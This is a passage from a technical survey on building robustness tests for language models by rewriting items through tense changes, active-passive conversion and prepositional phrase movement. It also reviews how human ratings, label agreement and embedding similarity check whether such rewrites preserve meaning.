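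Larger models did better, with Qwen2.5-32B labelling 91% of the uninterrupted building items correctly. Prompting worked less well. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B (2024) to imagine ways the event might be interrupted raised its accuracy on these items from 2% to 97%, but accuracy on activities such as running fell from 98% to zero because the model had stopped inferring completion for any verb.

Models that fail in these ways may still recognise tense and aspect, which is evidently easier than working out what follows from them. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could read both from the internal states of language models, where the two correspond to almost independent directions. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), six models shifted from past to present and future verb forms as the year named in the prompt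 became later.

Broader tests of reasoning about time are a poor substitute for tense rewrites. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) found that current benchmarks of this kind largely reward knowledge of how time typically works. A model can know that building a gazebo takes days and still answer the carpenter example incorrectly.

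## Converting between active and passive

Converting an active sentence to the passive makes its object the subject. For example, "The guard closed the gate" becomes "The gate was closed by the guard". In most sentences the truth conditions stay the same, and the exceptions mostly involve words such as "every", "many" and "not". A faulty conversion can also produce a sentence that looks correct but reverses who did what to whom.

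### The conversion step by step

A script starts from a parse of the active sentence, for example:

They close the large gate at noon.

1. Find the main verb ("close"), its subject ("they") and its direct object. The object is the whole phrase "the large gate", not just the noun.
2. Move the object to the front, where it becomes the new subject.
3. Put "be" into the form that the old verb had, and turn the old verb into a past participle. Since "close" is in the present tense, the result is "is closed" or "are closed".
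4. Add "by" and the old subject after the verb.
5. Correct the agreement and the pronouns. The new subject is singular, so the verb is "is closed", and "by they" becomes "by them".

The rest of the sentence stays where it was, which gives "The large gate is closed by them at noon". The third step works for all the common tenses:

| Active | Passive |
|---|---|
| closes | is closed |
| closed | was closed |
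| is closing | is being closed |
| has closed | has been closed |
| will close | will be closed |
| did not close | was not closed |

The last row needs an extra rule, because "did" only carries the tense and has to go once "was" does that job.

Kostić and colleagues use a parser to find the subject, verb and object, and fixed rules to decide whether a conversion is possible. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then writes the new sentence, with instructions to change only the main clause. Their version of the Maslow question begins "The idea that [original clause about motives] was proposed by Abraham Maslow", and the next sentence becomes "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" The answer options don't change, so "Hierarchy of needs" keeps the name it lost in the synonym version. This syntactic test combines passives with other operations, so its overall scores don't isolate the effect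 of passives.

### When a sentence can be converted

Kostić and colleagues attempt a conversion only if the parse meets these conditions:

| Direction | The parse must contain | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | A subject and a direct object | "It" as the subject, "have" as the main verb |
| Passive to active | A passive subject, a passive auxiliary such as "was", and an agent phrase such as "by the guard" | None |

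They don't give reasons for the exclusions, but examples suggest some possible ones. "Have" usually describes possession, and in that sense it has no normal passive: "The guard has a key" would become "A key is had by the guard". "The guard has closed the gate" is still allowed, because its main verb is "close". "It" often refers to nothing in particular, so "It takes an hour" would become "An hour is taken by it".

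Other sentences are also hard to make passive, but the conditions don't exclude them. "Ana resembles her mother" has no natural passive, and "The guard hurt himself" would become "Himself was hurt by the guard". The language model has to detect such cases.

A passive without an agent, such as "The gate was closed", can't be reversed because the active sentence would have no subject. A script could supply "someone", but the wind may have closed the gate, or the sentence may mean only that the gate wasn't open. The parser must also recognise which "by" phrases name an agent. Otherwise, the script would turn "The gate was closed by noon" into "Noon closed the gate".

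In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) generated passives for NLI training under stricter conditions. They excluded "be" as well as "have", and skipped sentences with a personal pronoun as subject or object. They also required exactly one noun phrase after the verb, which rules out sentences with two objects, such as "Ana gave the guard a key".

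### When the truth conditions survive

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that an active sentence can be true while its passive is false. He compared "Everyone in the room knows at least two languages" with "At least two languages are known by everyone in the room". Suppose that one person in the room knows only French and German, and another knows only Spanish and Italian. Chomsky held that, on the normal interpretation, the active sentence is true and the passive is false, because the two people have no language in common.

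The two interpretations differ in scope, that is, in which quantifier applies first:

- For every person *x*, there are at least two languages that *x* knows.
- There are at least two languages *y* such that every person knows *y*.

The second statement entails the first, but the first doesn't entail the second.

Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal replied in *An Integrated Theory of Linguistic Descriptions* (1964) that both sentences allow both readings. Someone can say "Everyone in the room knows at least two languages, namely English and French", which gives the active sentence the reading that Chomsky found in the passive. If they are right, the conversion preserves the possible meanings and changes only which one comes to mind first.

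Converting between active and passive can change which reading people choose when a sentence has two quantifiers, and the test label depends on that reading. For example, "Everyone in the room knows at least two languages" becomes "At least two languages are known by everyone in the room". Given the hypothesis "The people in the room have a language in common", many readers would answer "neutral" for the active premise and "entailment" for the passive. A script should therefore skip sentences with a quantifier in both the subject and the object. "Ana knows at least two languages" is safe to convert because a name has no scope to exchange with the quantifier.

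The passive of "The guard did not close the gate" has the same truth conditions as the active, but when a negated sentence contains even one quantifier, the conversion can change its meaning. If 200 arrows fly at a target and half of them hit it, "Many arrows did not hit the target" is true. Its passive, "The target was not hit by many arrows", would normally mean that few arrows hit it, which is false.

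Converting a sentence to the passive can make adverbs of intention, such as "deliberately", ambiguous. "The police deliberately arrested Ana" means that the police intended the arrest. "Ana was deliberately arrested by the police" can mean the same, but it can also mean that Ana intended to get arrested.

Only some idioms keep their meaning in the passive. "The minister spilled the beans" does, but "The guard kicked the bucket" does not, because "The bucket was kicked by the guard" refers to a literal bucket.

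Finally, the rewrite must keep the agent. "The guard closed the gate" entails "The gate was closed", but not the other way round. If the shorter passive replaces the active sentence in a premise, "A guard closed something" no longer follows. If it replaces the active sentence in a passage, the passage no longer contains the answer to "Who closed the gate?" English speakers often omit the agent, so a language model that produces natural-sounding sentences may omit it too.

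### Emphasis and awkward sentences

The passive suits a text that is already about the object of the verb. "The gate was closed by the guard" is a natural answer to "What happened to the gate?" but an odd one to "What did the guard do?" The second question also causes a problem when the model must copy its answer from the text, because "closed the gate" appears word for word in the active sentence but not in the passive.

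English sentences tend to begin with familiar information and end with new information, but automatic conversion ignores this. In StylePTB, "He also received 20-year sentences for each of the 24 passengers injured" becomes "20-year sentences also were received by him", followed by the phrase about the passengers. The new information now comes first, and "by him" separates the prison sentences from the phrase that explains what they were for. "Also" has moved too, and could now suggest that he received something besides the prison sentences.

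Lyu and colleagues asked three people to rate a sample of such pairs out of 5, and active-to-passive rewrites averaged 4.93 for clarity and 5.00 for keeping the content. Sentences this awkward may be rare, or the raters may have been lenient. Either way, awkward sentences pose the same problem for a tester as unnatural synonyms.

### Role swaps

A correct conversion changes both the order of the nouns and the form of the verb. Changing only one of them reverses the roles:

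| | Active verb | Passive verb |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer first | The lawyer saw the actor. (original) | The lawyer was seen by the actor. (roles reversed) |
| Actor first | The actor saw the lawyer. (roles reversed) | The actor was seen by the lawyer. (same meaning) |

With a few verbs the reversal hardly matters. If the buyer met the seller, the seller met the buyer.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, included both real passives and role swaps in a study of model updates. They trained BERT-base and its larger replacement, BERT-large, to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, then counted the items that BERT-base got right and BERT-large got wrong. Each row of the table represents 500 pairs built on the same pattern.

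| Example | Paraphrase? | BERT-base errors | Newly wrong, one BERT-large run | Newly wrong, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy missed the game. / The game was missed by Jeremy. | Yes | 0.1% | 9.3% | 58.0% |
| Christian remembers Alyssa. / Alyssa is remembered by Christian. | Yes | 0.1% | 90.0% | 95.5% |
| Sara took the castle. / Sara was taken by the castle. | No | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

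BERT-base accepted nearly all the real passives, but also nearly all the castle pairs. It correctly rejected pairs such as "Shannon is proposing to Samantha" and "Samantha is proposing to Shannon", but did badly when the nouns stayed in place and only the verb changed. The 0.1% for BERT-large in the last row does not indicate success, because BERT-base had got almost none of those pairs right.

The gap between 9.3% and 58.0% comes from the random starting point of training. Xie and colleagues found that a model tended to pass or fail almost every item of a given type. Testing 500 items of one type may therefore reveal little more than testing a handful, and results from a single training run can be misleading.

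### HANS

A model could reject "Sara was taken by the castle" simply because castles don't take people. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) avoids this problem in HANS, an NLI test set built from templates, by using nouns such as "senators" and "managers" that can plausibly either perform or receive the action.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is hard to tell whether a sentence with reversed roles is neutral or a contradiction. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral", but the premise gives the impression that the actor didn't, which suggests "contradiction".

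The table shows the accuracy of four models trained on MNLI, with 1,000 items per row. SPINN, a 2016 model, takes each sentence and its parse as input.

| Premise → hypothesis | Correct label | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
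| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

BERT would have scored perfectly on a test with only real passives. The other two rows suggest that it answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. MNLI's training data encourages this shortcut, with 2,158 examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it. People don't seem to use this shortcut. On HANS as a whole, crowd workers scored 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, and three linguists averaged 97%.

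Training on examples like those in HANS helped, but could also create a new shortcut. In one experiment, the added examples included passives with reversed roles but none with the roles preserved. BERT then scored 0% on passives that preserved the roles, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

### Adding swaps and passives to the training data

Min and colleagues tried a much smaller intervention, adding up to 1,215 examples to about 297,000 from MNLI. Some runs used inverted sentences and others used passives. To invert a sentence, a script swaps the subject and object but keeps the verb active, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The original and inverted sentences form a pair labeled non-entailment.

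Inverted sentences worked best. BERT's accuracy on the HANS items where word overlap suggests the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The gain did not extend to passives:

| HANS items | No added examples | 101 inverted | 405 inverted | 1,215 inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object exchanged | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Passive premise, roles reversed | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
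| Passive premise, roles kept | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |

(The first column averages 100 training runs, which is why BERT scores 19% on exchanges here and 0% in the earlier table.)

With 1,215 inverted examples, BERT answered "entailment" for 67% of the real passives and for 87% of those with reversed roles, so it accepted the wrong inference more often than the right one. A model that checks the order of the nouns and ignores the form of the verb would err in this direction, since the nouns change places in a real conversion and keep their order in a reversed one. Min and colleagues suggest instead that BERT may have learned too little about passives in its original training for a few examples to fix the problem.

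Adding passives to the training data helped less. One method gave BERT each sentence with a correct passive and a passive with reversed roles, but BERT scored at most 54% on the overlap items after training on any set of passives. On HANS's reversed passives, it scored only 1% after training on the largest set. LIT converted the premise and hypothesis together, so the nouns changed places in both, and its small drop on passives is therefore not evidence against this weakness.

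### Passives in FLUKE

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on passives written by GPT-4o. Human annotators accepted 76% of the passives for the classification tasks as correct and fluent, and the researchers discarded the rest.

Their score is the share of items that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right (*b* + *h* in the notation used earlier). For named entity recognition, it is the average change in F1. The table compares passives with small punctuation edits, which give a rough idea of how much GPT-5's results vary when almost nothing has changed. The averages cover eight models, except those for instructions and mathematics, which cover five.

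| Task | Passive, average of models | Passive, GPT-5 | Punctuation, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 26.2% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| Following instructions | 9.8% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Recognition of names | 7.7% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Sentiment | 6.8% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Contradictions in dialogue | 6.6% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| School mathematics | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

On instructions, names and mathematics, converting sentences to the passive changed GPT-5's results about as much as changing punctuation did, or less. The difference is largest on coreference, where the model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. But each test has fewer than 100 items, so that difference is nine changed results against two.

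Coreference is also where a shift in emphasis should matter most. "Billy beat Tommy" and "Tommy was beaten by Billy" report the same event, but a following "he" is easier to connect with the subject. A model that favours the subject, or the first name it reads, will change its answer. Annotators relabelled the rewritten items and removed unclear ones, so real ambiguity probably explains only part of the result. The average covers a wide range, from 41.1% for T5, a 2019 model, to 9.5% for GPT-5.

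In a separate test, Otmakhova and colleagues swapped the two people without changing the verb, which changed the correct answer in 82% of the coreference items. GPT-5's result changed on 16.7% of these, compared with 9.5% of the passives. They also told GPT-5 that the text had been converted from active to passive. Its coreference score stayed the same, but the share of changed results on instructions rose by six percentage points.

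## Moving prepositional phrases

Moving a prepositional phrase changes the word order of a sentence but none of its words. StylePTB includes moves from the front of a sentence to the end, as when "In Indianapolis Lilly declined comment" becomes "Lilly declined comment in Indianapolis", and from the end to the front, as when "The dollar has been strong unlike 1987" becomes "Unlike 1987 the dollar has been strong". If the phrase is optional and the rest of the sentence is simple, the truth conditions normally stay the same. They can change if the phrase could modify more than one part of the sentence, or if the sentence contains a negation or a word such as "every".

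Lyu and colleagues had people rate how well their automatic rewrites kept the content. Moves to the back scored a perfect 5.00. Moves to the front scored 4.83, the lowest of the ten transfers rated, below even the tense changes. The dollar sentence suggests one possible reason. The original compares 1987 with the present, but the fronted version, read literally, compares 1987 with the dollar.

### Finding a phrase that can move

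A script uses the parse to find out what the phrase belongs to. Here is a simplified parse of the guard's sentence, where S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and PP a prepositional phrase:

[S [NP The guard] [VP closed [NP the large gate] [PP at noon]]]

The PP is directly inside the verb phrase, so it describes the closing. The script checks that it is the last phrase in the sentence, cuts it out and puts it before the subject. "The guard closed the gate of the castle" also ends in a PP, but its parse is different:

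[S [NP The guard] [VP closed [NP [NP the gate] [PP of the castle]]]]

This PP is part of the noun phrase and has to stay there.

Semanticists have a notation that shows why optional phrases can move. It treats the sentence as a list of conditions on an event *e*:

∃*e* (closing(*e*) ∧ agent(*e*, the guard) ∧ object(*e*, the gate) ∧ at(*e*, noon))

In words, there is an event that is a closing, is carried out by the guard, affects the gate and happens at noon. Reordering conditions joined by "and" (∧) doesn't change whether they all hold, so the sentence can mention noon first or last.

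| Role of the phrase | Original | Fronted version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | Ana read the book on Monday. | On Monday Ana read the book. | Same truth conditions |
| Required by the verb | Ana put the book on the table. | On the table Ana put the book. | Same truth conditions, but often unnatural |
| Part of a noun phrase | Ana read the end of the book. | Of the book Ana read the end. | Unnatural at best |
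| Part of a noun phrase, but could describe the event | Ana painted the gate in the garden. | In the garden Ana painted the gate. | The painting, not just the gate, is now in the garden |

The parse alone may not show whether the verb requires the phrase, because "put the book on the table" and "read the book on Monday" can have the same structure. A rough test is to delete the phrase. "Ana put the book" is incomplete, so "on the table" should not be moved. The test fails for some fixed combinations, such as "looked after" in "The guard looked after the horses". "The guard looked" is complete, so the test allows the move, but "After the horses the guard looked" no longer means that the guard took care of them.

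These restrictions help explain why StylePTB has so few pairs for this operation. For example, in "The controls on cooperatives appeared relatively liberal", the phrase "on cooperatives" is in the middle of the sentence and modifies "controls", so a script can delete it but not move it.

Negative phrases need an extra rule. "The guard closed the gate at no point" becomes "At no point did the guard close the gate", with "did" before the subject. A script that only moves the phrase would produce an ungrammatical sentence.

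### Attachment

"The guard saw the man with binoculars" can mean that the guard looked through the binoculars, with the phrase attached to the verb, or that the man had them, with the phrase attached to the noun. "With binoculars the guard saw the man" has only the first meaning. Someone who read the original the second way would label the hypothesis "The man had binoculars" as "entailment", but the label for the fronted version is "neutral". A parser outputs only one attachment, and if it wrongly attaches the phrase to the verb, the script will front a phrase that should have stayed with its noun.

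Moving a prepositional phrase to the end of a sentence can make the sentence ambiguous. In "On Monday the guard said that the gate was broken", "on Monday" refers to when he spoke. In "The guard said that the gate was broken on Monday", it could also refer to when the gate was broken, and many readers would take it that way. A script can avoid this error by skipping sentences with more than one verb phrase.

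A place phrase at the front of a sentence can also limit where a claim applies instead of giving the location of an event. *On the frame-setting interpretation of locative modifiers* paraphrases "In Japan, Mickey is popular" as a statement about the situation in Japan, and notes that this reading has different truth conditions from one on which the phrase names a location. The sentence can be true even if Mickey is not in Japan. "Mickey is popular in Japan" has the same reading, so moving the phrase preserves the meaning. But "In Italy Ana was married" can mean that Italian law counted her as married, whereas "Ana was married in Italy" usually means that the wedding took place there.

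Language models may have a default attachment for ambiguous prepositional phrases. In *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, Arnold and Gröbner (2025) gave 100 prompts to a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, Google's 2024 model. One prompt states that a carpenter has a saw and a beam has a notch, then ends with "The carpenter cuts the beam with a". The model completed the prompts with the instrument, such as "saw", in 75% of cases, the attribute, such as "notch", in 4%, and some other word in 21%. Changing the output of a single attention head reduced instruments to 33% and raised attributes to 36%.

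If a model has the same default when it reads, it will interpret the binoculars sentence and its fronted version alike, and will give consistent answers even when the original meant that the man had the binoculars. The experiment doesn't establish that models have this default when they read, because it tested only how one small model completes sentences.

### Scope and pronouns

"Two students failed in every class" can mean either of two things:

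- There are two students *x* such that, for every class *c*, *x* failed in *c*.
- For every class *c*, there are two students *x* who failed in *c*.

"In every class two students failed" strongly favours the second reading. If there are ten classes, the first reading requires two students who each failed all ten, but the second allows twenty students who each failed one. "Some student failed in more than one class" therefore follows only from the first. As with passives, a script should skip sentences in which the move could reverse the order of two quantifiers.

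With negation, the label can reverse completely. "Ana did not leave because of the noise" has these readings:

- Not (the noise made Ana leave). She probably left for another reason.
- The noise made (Ana not leave). She stayed.

"Ana did not leave because of the noise" can mean either that she left for some other reason or that the noise made her stay. "Because of the noise Ana did not leave" has only the second reading. For the hypothesis "Ana left", a reader who chose the first reading of the original would probably answer "entailment", but the fronted version contradicts the hypothesis. The order of conditions on an event doesn't matter when "and" joins them all, but "not" applies to a group of conditions, and moving a phrase can take it out of that group.

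Moving a phrase can also change who a pronoun can refer to. In "She sleeps badly in Ana's flat", "she" is normally someone other than Ana, but "she" can be Ana in "In Ana's flat she sleeps badly". Testers should therefore relabel coreference items after this transformation, even when the sentence contains no quantifier or negation.

### Emphasis

English can express the same claim in many word orders. Birner, in *Discourse Functions at the Periphery*, lists 18 ways to report that some pots are sitting in a tank. She argues that such sentences can have the same truth conditions but differ in how they connect to the preceding text. When a speaker fronts a phrase that would normally follow the verb, its content has to be familiar from the preceding text, or at least easy to infer from it.

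In one of Birner's examples, a television cook mentions a big tank in a kitchen and continues, "in the tank are sitting all of these pots". This word order works because he has just introduced the tank. If he had introduced the pots instead, "in a great big tank are sitting all of the pots" would sound wrong. This example also reverses the subject and the verb, but another of Birner's moves only the phrase. After "I spent an hour cleaning out the refrigerator last night", "my husband was relaxing in the bathtub" sounds natural, but "in the bathtub my husband was relaxing" sounds odd. A script that rewrites one sentence at a time can't detect this problem because it depends on the preceding sentence.

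Time phrases can move more freely, and a story can begin with "At noon". But a time phrase at the front often applies to the sentences after it as well. For example, "At noon the guard closed the gate. The visitors left." suggests more strongly than "The guard closed the gate at noon. The visitors left." that the visitors also left at about noon. Moving the phrase could therefore affect the answer to "When did the visitors leave?", although the truth conditions of the rewritten sentence have not changed.

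### The SICK-NL stress tests

In *SICKNL*, Wijnholds and Moortgat (2021) tested prepositional phrase movement in Dutch. Their dataset, SICK-NL, is a translation of SICK, an English NLI dataset of almost 10,000 pairs based mainly on image captions. Dutch can express an ongoing action with "aan het" and a verb, and a prepositional phrase can come after or before these words. For example, "A woman is wakeboarding on a lake" can be either "Een vrouw is aan het wakeboarden op een meer" or "Een vrouw is op een meer aan het wakeboarden".

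Wijnholds and Moortgat found 88 sentences with this structure and swapped the prepositional phrase and the verb group. The sentences occurred in 225 NLI pairs, 116 of them in the test set, and the pairs kept their labels. They also checked whether the models predicted that each version of a sentence entails the other.

A companion test, with 383 sentences and 576 test pairs, replaced the continuous present with the simple present, so "De man is aan het zwemmen" ("The man is swimming") became "De man zwemt". The simple form can describe an ongoing action in Dutch, but "The man swims" usually describes a habit in English, so the test wouldn't transfer directly to English.

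The table gives accuracy for three models from 2020 or earlier, all trained on SICK-NL. The last two columns show how often the models recognised the entailment between the two versions.

| Rewrite | Model | Original pairs | Rewritten pairs | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase moved | BERTje | 81.0% | 78.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Phrase moved | Multilingual BERT | 87.9% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 80.7% |
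| Phrase moved | RobBERT | 76.7% | 75.9% | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| Continuous to simple | BERTje | 84.6% | 86.7% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Continuous to simple | Multilingual BERT | 86.1% | 84.9% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Continuous to simple | RobBERT | 82.8% | 82.0% | 86.2% | 84.3% |

Wijnholds and Moortgat conclude that moving the phrase has a much stronger effect than changing the verb form, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. After the phrase was moved, BERTje and multilingual BERT each got three fewer of the 116 pairs right, and RobBERT got one fewer. RobBERT's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points in both tests.

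The entailment columns support the conclusion better. The models missed the entailment between the two word orders in 15% to 27% of cases, compared with 5% to 16% for the two verb forms. The two word orders contain the same words, so a model that answered "entailment" whenever the words matched, as BERT seemed to do on HANS, would have scored 100%.

### Later tests

There is little direct evidence on this operation. The Dutch test comes closest, but it has only 88 sentences, doesn't move the phrase to the front and predates current models. More recent tests either don't move optional prepositional phrases or combine the movement with other changes.

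Kostić and colleagues' syntactic test of 23 models uses eight operations, none of which moves an optional prepositional phrase. The closest is the dative alternation, which turns "gave the guard a key" into "gave a key to the guard". *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewriting test items, has a general operation for restructuring grammar, such as changing clause order or voice, but a tester couldn't use it to test the movement of prepositional phrases separately.

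*Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) includes swaps of two prepositional phrases, such as "to the mall" and "with my sister" in "I went to the mall with my sister on Sunday". However, it measures which order models prefer, and a model that prefers one order could still answer questions about both correctly.

In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested language models' answers to Hindi and Malayalam versions of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Word order is fairly free in both languages. In Hindi, for example, the words for "in the field" can come before or after the verb in "The child is playing in the field". A language model grouped words that belong together, and a program then shuffled the groups within each sentence. To preserve attachment and scope, the program didn't move groups across punctuation or conjunctions.

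Reordering lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models on the Hindi problems by between 3.7 and 31.2 percentage points when the prompt told them to think step by step but gave no worked example. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, had the largest drop, but it lost only 8.2 points when the prompt included one worked example. Gemma-4-12B, a 2026 model, lost only 3 to 4 points on multiple-choice science questions in Hindi. All these results combine the effect of moving phrases like "in the field" with the effect of moving subjects, objects and verbs.

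The shuffling also damaged some questions. A Gemini model judged only 41.9% of one reordered set identical in meaning to the originals. It rated 48.7% as slightly distorted but solvable, and 9.4% as impossible to solve. With the same step-by-step prompt, scores fell by 10.4 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and by 31.2 points for Llama. Unsolvable questions could explain most of GPT-OSS-20B's drop but less than a third of Llama's.

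Some of the answers that Nhayakkat and colleagues count as reasoning errors may arise because the reordering changes which noun a clause modifies. In one problem, Mary is two years younger than Joan, who is five years older than Jessa. Jessa is 20, and the problem asks for the sum of the three ages. In the original Hindi, Joan is the last person named before "who". After the reordering it is Mary, so a reader could reasonably take Mary to be five years older than Jessa. The sum would then be 72, but the answer key has 68.

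## How meaning preservation is checked

A careful reader can spot the fault in the reordered problem about Mary and Joan, but a test set may contain thousands of rewritten items, so testers either score every item automatically or ask people to judge a sample. Many of these checks measure something other than meaning, such as naturalness or shared wording, so an item can pass even if its truth conditions have changed or its label is wrong.

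### Human ratings

For StylePTB, Lyu and colleagues had three people rate samples of ten automatic transfers from 1 to 5 for clarity, content and style. All three tense changes scored 5.00 for content, as did deleting adjectives and adverbs and deleting whole subordinate statements. Deleting a prepositional phrase scored 4.97, although removing "on cooperatives" from "The controls on cooperatives appeared relatively liberal" leaves the controls unidentified.

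The raters gave near-perfect scores to edits that remove information or move an event into the future, so they were not judging truth conditions. They probably judged whether the script changed only what it was meant to change. That criterion is reasonable for a style-transfer dataset, but the scores don't show whether a label is still correct after the edit.

The samples also seem to have been small, since the average ratings are all multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be if three people each rated ten sentences per transfer. If 26% of a script's output were faulty, a sample of ten would contain no faulty sentences about 5% of the time. The ratings also leave out the synonym and antonym transfers, which make up more than two-fifths of StylePTB's pairs.

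Gui and colleagues had three native speakers rate TextFlint's word replacements, using 100 pairs of original and rewritten texts for each operation and task. The speakers rated the texts for plausibility (whether a text is natural, logical and appropriate) and grammaticality. The table gives the average ratings before and after each operation, with synonyms taken from word embeddings.

| Operation and scale | Opinions in reviews | Parts of speech | NLI | Reading comprehension |
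|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, plausibility | 4.02 → 4.11 | 3.70 → 3.52 | 3.79 → 3.46 | 3.36 → 3.51 |
| Antonym, plausibility | 4.09 → 4.03 | 3.71 → 3.67 | 3.69 → 3.82 | 3.36 → 3.23 |
| Tense, plausibility | 3.99 → 4.04 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.76 → 3.60 | 3.36 → 3.16 |
| Synonym, grammaticality | 3.99 → 3.94 | 3.68 → 3.82 | 3.68 → 3.67 | 3.76 → 3.70 |
| Antonym, grammaticality | 4.01 → 3.77 | 3.68 → 3.72 | 3.58 → 3.60 | 3.76 → 3.64 |
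| Tense, grammaticality | 3.99 → 3.75 | 3.71 → 3.79 | 3.73 → 3.65 | 3.76 → 3.56 |

Neither scale measures whether meaning is preserved, because each describes one text rather than the relation between two. "The soup is cold" is as natural and grammatical as "The soup is hot". On NLI, antonyms raised plausibility and synonyms lowered it, so using plausibility to measure meaning preservation would favor antonyms. Most of the changes are also too small to interpret, because the unmodified NLI texts that Gui and colleagues sampled for different operations already had averages ranging from 3.55 to 3.79.

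In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed judges the original and the rewrite side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". Morris and colleagues required an average rating of 4 out of 5, which corresponds to "Agree". They avoided asking how similar the texts were, because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words.

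They collected ten judgments on each of 100 successful rewrites for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28, and those from GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. One TextFooler rewrite changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Two later studies found similar problems. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning, whether or not they saw the context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common methods each produced many invalid substitutes.

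Judges can disagree even when the question is clear. In the study by Morris and colleagues, an average of only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer for an item. Averaging scores over many items also hides the bad ones, so a tester should count the items that score below the threshold.

### Agreement on the new label

A tester can have people do the task on the rewritten items, rather than ask them about meaning, and compare their answers with the labels in the answer key. Experts checked LIT's tense and passive rewrites this way. This is the most direct check of whether a transformation preserves the label, but it can't show that the meaning is unchanged.

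*Double Perturbation* (2021) uses label agreement as a measure of meaning. Annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym replacement for 85% of original texts. They did so for 71% of altered texts, which were chosen because one more synonym replacement would change a model's prediction. These figures are useful estimates of how often the sentiment label survives, but they probably overestimate how often the meaning does.

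Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied the label check on a large scale. They ran attacks, including TextFooler, on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and filtered the successful rewrites in two stages:

1. An automatic filter kept only rewrites that fooled all three models used in the attacks. It also removed word-level rewrites that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept the sentence-level rewrites that an automatic measure scored as most similar to their originals.
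2. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining item. To qualify, they had to get at least 85% of 20 training examples right. An item survived if at least four of the five agreed and the majority label matched the original one.

Averaged over the attack methods, the share of successful rewrites that passed both stages ranged from 3.9% on duplicate questions to 14.2% on sentiment. For TextFooler on MNLI, the share was 2.5%.

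In Wang and colleagues' breakdown, the first stage removed 60% to 80% of the rewrites, many of them because they failed to fool a second or third model, which doesn't show that their meaning changed. Of the rewrites that reached the annotators, about 30% to 40% failed because the annotators didn't agree enough and 20% to 30% because the majority chose a new label. Roughly a third to a half kept a clear, correct label. These figures don't support their summary that around 90% of the rewrites either changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

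The filter can also make the surviving items look better than they are. Wang and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 85% to 92%, depending on the task, by comparing one random annotator's label with the majority label. Since at least four of the five annotators had to agree, the expected score could not be below 80%. New annotators would give a fairer estimate.

### Sentence-embedding similarity

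Many automatic checks turn the original and the rewrite into vectors and require their cosine similarity to exceed a threshold. Lyu and colleagues computed this similarity with BERT for StylePTB. The table compares their results with the human ratings for content.

| Transfer | Truth conditions | Content rating | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To present tense | Changed | 5.00 | 0.982 |
| Information added | Changed | Not rated | 0.981 |
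| To future tense | Changed | 5.00 | 0.978 |
| Prepositional phrase to the front | Usually the same | 4.83 | 0.977 |
| Active to passive | Usually the same | 5.00 | 0.973 |
| To past tense | Changed | 5.00 | 0.971 |
| Prepositional phrase to the back | Usually the same | 5.00 | 0.969 |
| Passive to active | Usually the same | 5.00 | 0.960 |
| Prepositional phrase removed | Usually weakened | 4.97 | 0.953 |

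Any threshold that accepts the average passive sentence would also accept the average future-tense sentence. Sentences with added information score even higher, even though one of them adds the detail that customers are "waiting to buy seafood".

BERT was not originally trained to compare sentences, and encoders trained for that purpose do it better. Morris and colleagues cite correlations of 0.782 between human similarity ratings and scores from TextFooler's encoder, and 0.865 for a version of BERT trained on the task. But people can reasonably rate "The guard closed the gate" and "The guard opened the gate" as fairly similar, so even a score that correlated perfectly with human ratings could be high for two sentences with different truth conditions.

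Based on people's judgments, Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentence vectors. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect of these changes on attacks against BERT.

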